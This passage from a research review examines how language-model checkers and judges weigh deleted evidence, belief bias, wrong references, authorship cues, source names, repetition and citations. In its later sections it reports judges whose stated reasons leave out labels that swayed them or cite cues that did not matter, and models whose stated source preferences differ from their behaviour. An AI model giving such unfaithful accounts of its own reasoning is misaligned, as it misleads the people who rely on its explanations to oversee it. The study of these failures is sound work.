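| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 95.66 | 99.06 | 1 | 0 |

A verdict that stays the same after a deletion does not always come from memory. GPT-4o-mini cited only about 70% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so some of the rest must have stayed in the source after the first round of deletion. The annotators had also stopped once they had enough evidence, and may have left other supporting sentences unmarked. SUPPORT was still the right answer wherever such a sentence remained. The 39% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the model relied on something other than the text.

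The later rounds help separate the two explanations, because each round should remove more of the leftover evidence. By the fourth round, Gemini and Qwen had changed nearly all their original labels, which suggests that leftover evidence explains much of their early persistence. The 19% for GPT-4o-mini and the 27% for Llama are harder to explain this way. It is still possible, because models sometimes cited sentence numbers that didn't exist, in which case nothing was deleted.

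Deng and colleagues also looked for signs that Llama 3.1 8B was relying on memory. They recorded its internal state when it judged a claim without a document, then measured whether deleting evidence from a document moved the model towards that state. It did on FEVER and on collections of scientific and COVID-19 claims, though on the scientific claims the measure rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. This is weak evidence, because giving the model a source with most of the relevant sentences missing is bound to resemble giving it no source.

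There is better evidence that relying on memory leaves traces inside a model that don't show in its answers. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tested ways of detecting when Qwen, Mistral and Llama models rely on memory instead of the supplied text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, existing methods scored between 0.55 and 0.60. A simple classifier that used the models' internal states scored between 0.71 and 0.95, and removing every feature visible from outside the model hardly changed its score. People who use a model through a website can't see its internal states, so they must rely on behavioural tests such as deleting the evidence.

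### Training a checker to let go

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate but much less responsive to the evidence. Deng and colleagues trained it on FEVER claims together with their sources, labels and evidence, and its accuracy rose from 83.08% to 96.18%. Its sensitivity fell from 43.79% to 10.75%, meaning that it kept almost nine in ten of its correct verdicts after the evidence was removed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the fine-tuned version.

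Memory may not be the main reason. The researchers had excluded claims labelled NOT_ENOUGH_INFO, so every training example apparently had SUPPORT or REFUTE as its answer. A model trained this way learns that NOT_ENOUGH_INFO is never right, and may keep choosing between the other two labels whatever happens to the source. This is a different fault from relying on remembered facts, though just as dangerous in practice.

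The researchers' remedy, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), trains the model on two copies of each claim: one with the full source and the correct label, and one with the evidence removed and the label NOT_ENOUGH_INFO. Any supporting sentence left in the second copy would teach the model to ignore good evidence, so Deng and colleagues had three other models search for sentences the annotators had missed and removed those that a majority found.

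REAL raised sensitivity to 99.06% and kept accuracy at 95.66%. Sensitivity was also high, between 92% and 96%, on three collections that the model had not trained on. The REAL version was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary fine-tuned version on most of the material, but on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, it got 74.86% right, compared with 84.45% for the ordinary version. REAL may have made the model too ready to abstain when the evidence is scattered, as it is in that collection. The model may have been too ready to abstain on FEVER as well. It cited about 86% of the marked evidence, so some claims should still have had support after the first deletion, yet it abandoned almost all of its verdicts.

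These results show that developers can train a small model to change its verdict when the evidence is removed. We can't infer from them how much the leading models of 2026 need such training, because the largest checkers in the study were modest models from 2024 and 2025.

### When one piece of evidence is missing

A source more often contains part of the evidence than none of it. Jiayang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *InteGround*, collected 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence, then withheld some of the pieces. One claim was that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. The full evidence consisted of three statements:

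- The northern hemisphere is one of the earth's hemispheres.
- Each of the earth's hemispheres is a place.
- Summer is when a place gets the most sunlight.

Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still classified the evidence as entailing the claim when given only the first statement. Claude 3 Sonnet did so even when given only three statements about synonyms for sunlight and daylight. Jiayang and colleagues call this *rationalising*, meaning that the model supplies the missing information from its own knowledge.

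The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two of the four collections. EntailmentBank covers elementary science, like the example above, and WiCE pairs claims from Wikipedia articles with the web pages they cite. The last row shows a small classifier trained specifically on entailment problems. Guessing would get 50% in every column.

| Checker | EntailmentBank, all evidence | EntailmentBank, part missing | WiCE, all evidence | WiCE, part missing |
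|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 16.8 | 83.2 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4 | 26.5 | 83.2 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 34.4 | 68.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 67.9 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| Trained entailment classifier | 87.1 | 79.4 | 54.7 | 96.1 |

Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly accepted 83% of the claims when part of the science evidence was missing. This fits the idea that models fill gaps in the evidence with information from their training data, where elementary science is usually more common than the details of a Wikipedia article. GPT-4o did much better on the Wikipedia claims, with 85.3%.

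The results also depend on how strictly support is defined. Jiayang and colleagues removed pieces at random, so the missing piece could be the statement that a hemisphere is a place. Any reader would supply that, and the RTE definition of entailment allows it. Strict support forbids it in principle, but it's hard to count supplying such an obvious fact as a fault in a checker. EntailmentBank spells out many such steps, so low scores on it reflect both harmless gap-filling and the serious kind, in which the model supplies the fact about summer.

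In the same table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.2% of the incomplete cases in WiCE but recognised only 44.2% of the complete ones, so it raised a false alarm on more than half of the supported claims. The trained classifier had the same problem. A test that used only incomplete evidence would have ranked these two checkers first without revealing their false alarms. All the language models in the study date from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results differ so much from Claude 3 Sonnet's that today's models may not fail in the same direction.

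### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Logic gives a cleaner test of whether belief affects a verdict, because the rules leave no room for dispute about background knowledge. A *syllogism* is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, whether or not they are true in fact. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

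- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The argument about whales is valid even though its conclusion is false. The argument about roses has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises would still be true if roses were mosses. People often misjudge such arguments. *Belief bias*, also called the content effect, is the tendency to judge whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. Attestation bias is similar, but it occurs in ordinary reading rather than formal logic, and the claim only has to be familiar.

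Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict. Twelve models were more accurate where logic and belief agreed, by as much as 46.9 points. But the size of this gap can be misleading because of how the researchers classified nonsense conclusions. They had rewritten half the syllogisms with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons" to remove the influence of meaning, and they counted the conclusions of these as unbelievable. As a result, most of the "unbelievable" conclusions are meaningless, and most invalid arguments fall in the group where logic and belief supposedly agree.

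Based on the published counts, a program that always answered "invalid" would be right 78% of the time when validity and believability agree and 26% of the time when they conflict. It would show a 52-point bias without using the content. The last column below estimates the gap that each model's overall tendency to answer "valid" or "invalid" would produce if believability had no effect.

| Model | Logic and belief agree (%) | Logic and belief conflict (%) | Gap (points) | Gap expected without belief bias |
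|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | about +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 | +28.0 | about +30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 | about +4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 | +1.4 | under +1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | +0.8 | under +1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | about −25 |

Llama 3.3 70B accepted only 46.7% of the valid arguments, and this low acceptance rate accounts for roughly 23 points of its 31.6-point gap. A low acceptance rate could also account for Qwen3-Next's whole gap. Gemma 3 too seems to favour believable conclusions, once its results are adjusted for the fact that it accepted far too many arguments of every kind. Without that adjustment, it appears to have the opposite bias. This objection doesn't apply to the strongest models, because they made almost no mistakes of any kind.

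Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided the problem with 1,280 syllogisms made entirely of real words, half of them with true conclusions. They calculated the effect of plausibility separately for valid and invalid arguments and averaged the two, which cancels out a general preference for "invalid". Qwen 2.5 32B, answering immediately, accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It rejected 98% of invalid arguments with a false conclusion but only 68% of those with a true one. This gives a content effect of 0.348, on a scale where 0 means plausibility has no effect and 1 means it determines the answer.

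Reasoning step by step reduced the effect to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Belief bias now has its own competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which presents an entry combining a language model with symbolic logic, describes how the organisers reduce a system's score if its accuracy depends on plausibility.

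### Why models confuse "valid" with "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model calculates a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers separately averaged the points for arguments that the model called valid and those it called invalid, then took the direction from the invalid average to the valid one. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model called true or false.

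In Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen3-14B, the directions for validity and plausibility had a similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. If the models kept the two concepts apart, the directions would have little in common. As a control, the researchers compared validity with two other yes-or-no distinctions. Those similarities stayed between -0.17 and 0.17, so the overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't just reflect a general difference between "yes" and "no" answers.

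Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether one judgement affects the other, since a similarity between directions doesn't prove it. When they added the plausibility direction to the model's internal state while it was judging an argument, its verdict on validity reliably changed in some of the later layers. Adding the validity direction changed its verdicts on whether statements were true. Across ten models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, models whose two directions were more similar also tended to show a stronger content effect.

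The researchers used the same analysis to develop a remedy. They calculated the average difference between the model's state when judging arguments and when judging facts, then added a scaled version of this difference to that state while the model judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen 2.5 32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, with no loss of accuracy. Someone who only has access to a model's answers can't apply this remedy.

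Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the confusion comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so a model rarely sees validity without truth. This explanation seems plausible, and it would also fit attestation bias, since the sources people quote in support of a claim usually do support it.

They also found that step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect in the models' answers, but the two internal directions stayed about as similar as before. Reasoning seems to help the models work around the confusion without removing it. If so, the content effect could return whenever a model answers without reasoning first, and developers often have checkers answer this way to save money.

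### Is the bias fading?

On short formal problems, strong models have almost stopped showing belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B both got more than 98% of syllogisms right when validity conflicted with the believability of the conclusion, and stronger models have appeared since. GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than several models that did badly, so size doesn't explain the high scores.

A test closer to everyday checking gave a similar result. An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers, often by marking a candidate answer against a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong one. For example, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper, with Joyce John II, who never played football. The judge only has to compare the candidate with the given reference,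 so a candidate that names Joyce John II should now pass.

The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements on SciQ with the original references and with random wrong ones.

| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0 | 85.2 |
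| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Most of the errors were rejections of candidates that matched the wrong reference. In another test, Lee and colleagues chose wrong references that agreed with what the judge would have answered, and the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently compare a candidate with a reference, but not when the reference contradicted what they had learned. They did worse when the wrong reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and GPT-3.5 had similar trouble with common names. They also did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

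A judge that rejects an absurd reference may be treating it as a typing error, as a human marker might. Wrong but sensible references were indeed less harmful, though GPT-4o still fell to 77.1% on SciQ. A more forceful instruction narrowed GPT-4o's drop with random references from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step widened the drop to 66.2, apparently because reasoning gave it more opportunity to reject the reference. The thinking version of Qwen3, which its developers had trained to reason, was much steadier than the ordinary version.

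Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the weakness. This holds for size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family. But it doesn't describe GPT-5 well. That model, released in August 2025, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is the clearest sign that the bias is fading.

The best evidence that models rely on what they already believe comes from question answering, not from checking. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote questions in which a familiar association competes with a decisive fact. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking in their training text, but the car has to be at the car wash too. On 500 everyday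 questions of this general kind, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues also described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked models who the scientist was. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of models from the same four families. In many cases the model got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. These questions test whether a model applies a fact, not whether it can identify that a text lacks one, so they don't give an error rate for checkers. But they show that a strong association can outweigh a plain statement in the prompt.

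The bias thus seems to be fading in tasks with short texts and explicit rules, such as judging a syllogism or comparing an answer with a reference. Editors' requests are usually less clear-cut, because the source may run to many pages, the claim may be nearly right, and the model has to notice when a fact it knows well is missing from the source. The deletion experiments of Deng and colleagues and the incomplete evidence in *InteGround* come closest to testing that ability, but neither included a model as strong as GPT-5.

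## How do models judge where a text comes from and whether to trust it?

The checkers described so far mostly received their sources as bare text. Real documents come with an author, a publisher and a date, which can also affect a checker's verdict.

Identifying where a text comes from and deciding how much to trust it are separate tasks, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose an editor asks a model who wrote an unsigned page about a vaccine. That is a question about provenance. The health agency and the manufacturer give different figures for the vaccine's benefit, so the editor then asks which one to print. Now the model has to decide how much weight to give each source. It might recognise the manufacturer's prose and still give the manufacturer's figure too much weight.

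Checking whether a passage strictly supports a claim doesn't require judging where the passage comes from or whether to trust it, because a passage supports the same claims whoever published it. If a checker accepts "may reduce" as support for "reduces" when the passage comes from a government agency, but rejects it when the same passage comes from an unknown blogger, it has responded to an *authority cue*. This is a surface feature that suggests a trustworthy source, such as a title, an institution's name or a citation.

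### Naming the author of a single text

The leading models of late 2026 can often tell who wrote a text just by reading it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text and a short instruction, with no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The models had to say whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and then which person or which company's model.

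The human-or-AI test scored judgments of a text's prose and its ideas separately, since a person may write up a model's ideas or have a model polish their own. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 55% and 54%, barely better than guessing. On a much larger version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and mislabelled only one of 9,687 English texts written by people. That is about as good as Pangram, a commercial detector trained for the purpose.

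Desai and colleagues tested whether models can recognise one another's writing. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. All the models wrote from the same briefs, so the company could not be identified from the topic. The table shows how often each model named the right company.

| Model asked | Texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models (%) | Texts by eight other companies' models (%) |
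|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 |

The models also had to explain their answers, and the three best largely agreed on how each company's models write. They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and mixed curly and straight quotation marks. They recognised GPT by hedged claims, aphorisms and the lack of a comma before the last item in a list.

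Naming a person is harder because there are so many candidates. Fable 5.2 still named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On recent comments from the discussion site Reddit, it gave the right username 31% of the time. Its reported confidence also helped show which answers were right, since those with a confidence of 25% or more were correct 87% of the time.

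Fable 5.2's success at identifying authors depended heavily on how much of their writing it had probably seen in training. It named the author of 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had not posted there in that time. For stories, it named the author every time when the writer had more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, and 4% of the time when the writer had no profile there.

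Style is only part of how models identify authors. Among published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to disguise the author's style, two models' accuracy on a set of private reviews fell from about 41% to about 15%. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on stories fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%, so a story's content seems to reveal more about its author than a review's does. The best evidence that models can recognize style alone comes from the test of AI companies, where every model had the same briefs.

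Models have only recently become able to identify which model family wrote a text. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, gave models from early 2025 and before a short list of model families and asked them to pick the one that had produced a text. Many identified more than 90% of the texts from their own family but were poor at recognising most others. The high figure may mean little, because a model that always named its own family would get 100% on those texts. On mathematical solutions, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising GPT's work, when always answering "GPT" would have scored roughly 0.35.

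### When style points to the wrong origin

In the table's right-hand column, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each wrongly attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Yet Fable 5.2 had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by an earlier Kimi model, K2.5.

A model that doesn't recognise a new writer may guess a famous one instead, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most such errors. Kimi K3 seems to be an exception, because the models noticed the same dry wit in its texts as in Claude's, and much less of it in earlier Kimi texts. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output. If that is the cause, the models named the wrong author but recognised a style that Kimi K3 had learned from Claude.

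Deliberate imitation can have the same effect. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. For 74 of the 166 users whom it both said it knew and could identify from their real comments, it later mistook at least one of its own imitations for the user's writing. The researchers did not check whether the imitations would also fool people.

Models can assign a passage to the wrong speaker because of its style. The person responsible for a statement often didn't choose the words. A minister's speech may be in a speechwriter's style, and a translated interview in the translator's, but the statements are still the minister's and the interviewee's. Style is good evidence when a text has no reliable label. But when a document records who said something, a checker that overrides the record because of style can replace a correct attribution with a wrong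 one.

### Whose version of a fact do models prefer?

When two documents disagree, a model still has to choose which one to believe, even if it's clear where each came from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how a source's name affects that choice in 13 models with downloadable weights. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

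The researchers used invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not rely on memory. They produced 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one detail. For example, one table might describe a person as married and the other as widowed. They also invented the sources, which included government offices (such as the civil registry of a fictional town), local newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. Each model saw both tables and a question about the disputed detail, and had to choose between answers A and B.

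Models often favour whichever table comes first or second, or find one detail more plausible. To allow for this, the researchers showed every pair in both orders and compared each model's answer with and without the source names:

Source preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named)

Here *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A, with the probabilities of A and B adding up to 100%. Suppose a model gives "married" a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 80% when the first table carries the registry's name. The source preference is then 30 points. Gemma 3 4B shifted by an average of 29.6 points towards the government's version when one table came from a government office and the other was marked as having no source.

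All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All of them also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, while an academic title made only a small difference.

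A model can rank sources consistently even when the effects are small. Gemma 3 4B shifted only 3.4 points towards the government's table when the other table came from a social media user, so for this model, having any source at all mattered much more than which source it was.

The ranking can be reasonable. A civil registry is a better authority on who is married than an anonymous account, and a person with nothing else to go on would probably make the same choice. Schuster and colleagues don't claim to know how models should rank sources, and they point out that institutions can be wrong or captured by private interests. The preference becomes a fault when a checker uses it to decide whether a text supports a claim, or when something irrelevant can reverse it.

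Models do not always report their source preferences accurately. The researchers asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference went in the same direction as the model's behaviour but was stronger. In 38 cases, the stated preference and the behaviour were clearly opposed.

The models also rarely declined to choose. The researchers repeated the main experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is correct when two unsourced tables disagree about an invented person. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and the three OLMo models gave it 1% or less. Only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half (59%), which fell to 46% when the tables had sources. Adding the option did not change how 11 of the models ranked the sources.

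### Two copies count for more than two witnesses

Repeating a claim was enough to overturn the models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government office against a rival version from social media, the least favoured source. They presented the rival version in three ways to test whether the models responded to how many people backed it or to how often it appeared. The shifts in the table are averages across the 13 models, measured from a baseline of one government table against one social media table.

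| How the social media version appeared | Users behind it | Copies | Average shift (points) | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 2 | 2 | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 2 | 1 | 6.2 | Government |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 | Social media |

A second witness is a reason to take a claim more seriously, at least if the two witnesses are independent, but a second copy of the same statement is not. The models did almost the opposite. Adding a second user made little difference when the statement appeared only once, while repeating the statement made a large difference even when there was only one user.

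Repetition made information more persuasive even when it had no source. Gemma 3 4B shifted 29.6 points towards a government table over an unsourced one. Showing the unsourced table twice moved the model 45.9 points the other way, for a net shift of about 16 points towards the unsourced version.

Copies are common in ordinary research. A manufacturer's press release may appear almost word for word on many news sites, while the health agency's report appears only on the agency's own page. A system that collects documents by searching the web could give a model several copies of the press release and only one of the report.

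Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. They trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repeating the unsourced table from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, but it now remained when the unsourced table was repeated.

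The training examples had used only newspapers and individuals, so what the model learned had carried over to other kinds of source. It is unknown whether it would also carry over from tidy tables to real documents. Deleting the duplicates would also work in a test like this one, as the researchers acknowledge, but copies on the web are rarely identical.

All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning greatly reduced belief bias in the syllogism experiments, so it might also help a model notice that two tables are the same. The results therefore apply best to small models that answer without reasoning.

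### True claims with invented citations

A citation signals authority, and a model can in principle examine it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, which tests how citations affect a model's response to a claim. It contains 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with an invented one, so there are four combinations of true or false claim and real or invented citation, with about 55,000 prompts each. The researchers also tested the claims without a citation for comparison.

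Earlier work paired invented citations only with false claims, to test whether the citations made models more likely to accept the claims. The new condition pairs a true claim with an invented citation, which could lead the model to reject the claim. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response contained an error. The table gives the results for invented citations.

| Model | Errors on true claims (%) | Rise over no citation (points) | Effect on false claims |
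|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8 | 22.3 | Fewer errors |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3 | 19.6 | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 15.0 | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7 | 10.2 | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6 | 3.8 | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1 | 3.7 | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 3.2 | Little change |

Invented citations raised the error rates of all seven models on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. Real citations also raised them in six of the models, by as much as 15.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Gemma 4 31B was affected more than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

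Khurana and colleagues say every model did worst on true claims with invented citations, but their figures contradict this for two of the models. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 42% of false claims with no citation, compared with 24% of true claims with invented citations. For DeepSeek V3.2, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The prestige of the journal had little effect on error rates. The researchers sorted the venues in their invented citations into four tiers, from obscure to elite. Each model's error rate varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across the tiers, with no steady rise or fall. The regional origin of the cited author's surname also had little effect.

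### Deference or suspicion?

Khurana and colleagues present their main result as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority, but that would be a strange form of deference. A citation endorses the claim it accompanies, so a model that deferred to citations should accept both true and false claims more readily when they are cited.

Some models may reject a claim because its citation looks wrong. This would lead to more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones, which is the pattern that Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. Errors on false claims fell by 6.5 points for Claude and 13.9 for Llama.

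There was good reason to suspect many of the citations, since half came from a different field from the claim. The general-knowledge claims were based on Wikipedia and had no academic references, so the researchers used real references from the other three fields. A true statement about a film might cite a real but irrelevant medical paper. Error rates for true claims with invented citations were highest for general-knowledge claims, at 78% for Llama and 77% for Claude. With legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors in 7% of cases when the citation was also legal and in 36% when it came from another field. But Claude's overall error rate hardly depended on whether the citation matched the field of the claim.

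The wording of the prompts also matters. Opening the sentence with "According to" was one of the two most harmful citation formats for five of the seven models, while a bare name and year was the least harmful for six. As in the vaccine passage, naming a speaker changes the claim. The sentence "According to Smith (2019), water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" is false if Smith never made that claim. A model that rejects it has made no mistake about provenance, but a marker who considers only the boiling point will count an error.

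Errors were marked only yes or no, so the marks don't show what kind of error a model made. A model might accept a true claim but then describe the findings of the non-existent study, which would be an error of deference. This could explain why Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, though the longer prompts may simply have been harder to process.

So suspicion is the better explanation for three of the models, but the results don't show which explanation fits the other four. Asking each model whether the claim is true, and separately whether the cited work supports it, would help. An editor should also ask these questions separately, since a correct sentence with a bad reference needs a new reference, while a false sentence should be removed.

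The null result for prestige may be compatible with the ranking of governments over social media users, because the two experiments gave the models different amounts of information to work with. Schuster and colleagues made both versions of a fact equally plausible, so the name of the source was the only sensible basis for choosing. In AuthorityBench, the models could often use what they already knew about the claim. Authority cues may matter most when a model has little else to go on, though no experiment here tests this directly.

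### Labels that the explanations leave out

A label stating a text's source may affect a model's judgment without appearing in the model's explanation. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to give a brief reason. They added labels below the texts stating where each one came from, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and then swapped the labels. A judge that considered only the texts would make the same choice both times.

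With the question-and-answer pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, but only 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. The labels alone caused this 18-point difference. Dates had an even larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were reversed. Old answers to factual questions are often out of date, but GPT-4o had the full text of both answers and could have looked for outdated content.

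Marioriyad and colleagues report a full ranking of sources: expert, human, language model and unknown. The lower ranks have less support than the effect of "expert", because several of the differences are only 3 to 7 points, or three to seven choices out of 100 pairs. The differences did all point in the same direction for both judges and both kinds of text. The largest was 22 points, for Gemini's preference for stories labelled as human over stories labelled as machine-written. The researchers tested the "expert" label only on GPT-4o and only with the factual questions.

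The judges never mentioned a label in their explanations and justified every choice by qualities such as clarity and completeness. The instructions partly account for this, since they told the judge of factual answers to consider correctness and clarity and asked for only a brief reason. But someone relying on the explanations would have concluded that the labels had not influenced the judge.

Desai and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which a model cites a cue that hardly affects its answer. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts that contained dates. At most four of Claude's verdicts on the prose changed, and at most four on the ideas, no more than when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. Since explanations can omit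 cues that affect the verdict and cite cues that hardly do, the reliable way to find out whether a cue matters is to change it and see whether the verdict changes.

None of these studies applied that method to strict support. A suitable test would keep the passage and the claim the same and change only the publisher, from a national health agency to an anonymous blog. Every change of verdict would be an error. Until someone runs such a test, we can only infer how authority cues affect checkers from other tasks. In some of these, models choose facts or compare answers. In Fettach and De Bie's work, models mistake words such as "expert" for signs of manipulation.

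### Added references can fail or backfire

Some signs of authority don't make a text more convincing to language models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two real web passages that disagreed about a contentious question, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The models had to answer yes or no using only the passages. The researchers measured how often a model's answer matched each passage when it was paired with opposing ones, then had a language model edit the passage and measured again. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end.

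Compared with the control, adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a more neutral tone either made no difference or made the models less likely to choose it. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made them considerably more likely to choose it, although the line added no evidence. The models seemed to choose the passage that most obviously addressed the question, which resembles the reliance on word overlap.

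Wan and colleagues tested Llama 2, two models derived from it, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Because they left out web addresses and other information about the publisher, their finding that references had little influence is compatible with the later finding that named institutions have a lot. Another of their results has held up well. Models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with how often they sided with it over a conflicting one, much as models' stated and actual preferences among sources sometimes differ.

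In another test, adding references lowered a model's score, although earlier researchers had reported that LLM judges treat references as a sign of quality even when they are irrelevant. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly about judges' preferences in style, checked whether extra references would raise a model's score on a popular benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding genuine references on the general subject of each question cut the score by 49%. References chosen to fit the specific question, and spread through the answer as in an essay, cut it by 48%. In many cases, the judge's stated reason for marking the answer down was that the citations were unnecessary.

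This is good evidence that adding references doesn't always make a judge favour an answer, but it doesn't show that judges are unaffected by authority. The benchmark's standard instructions ask for concise, relevant answers, and unrequested references make an answer longer and less relevant. The labels in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment didn't have this drawback because they left the answers unchanged. A judge may therefore penalise an answer for listing references and still favour one labelled as an expert's.

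## Do models accept a coherent story in place of strict support?

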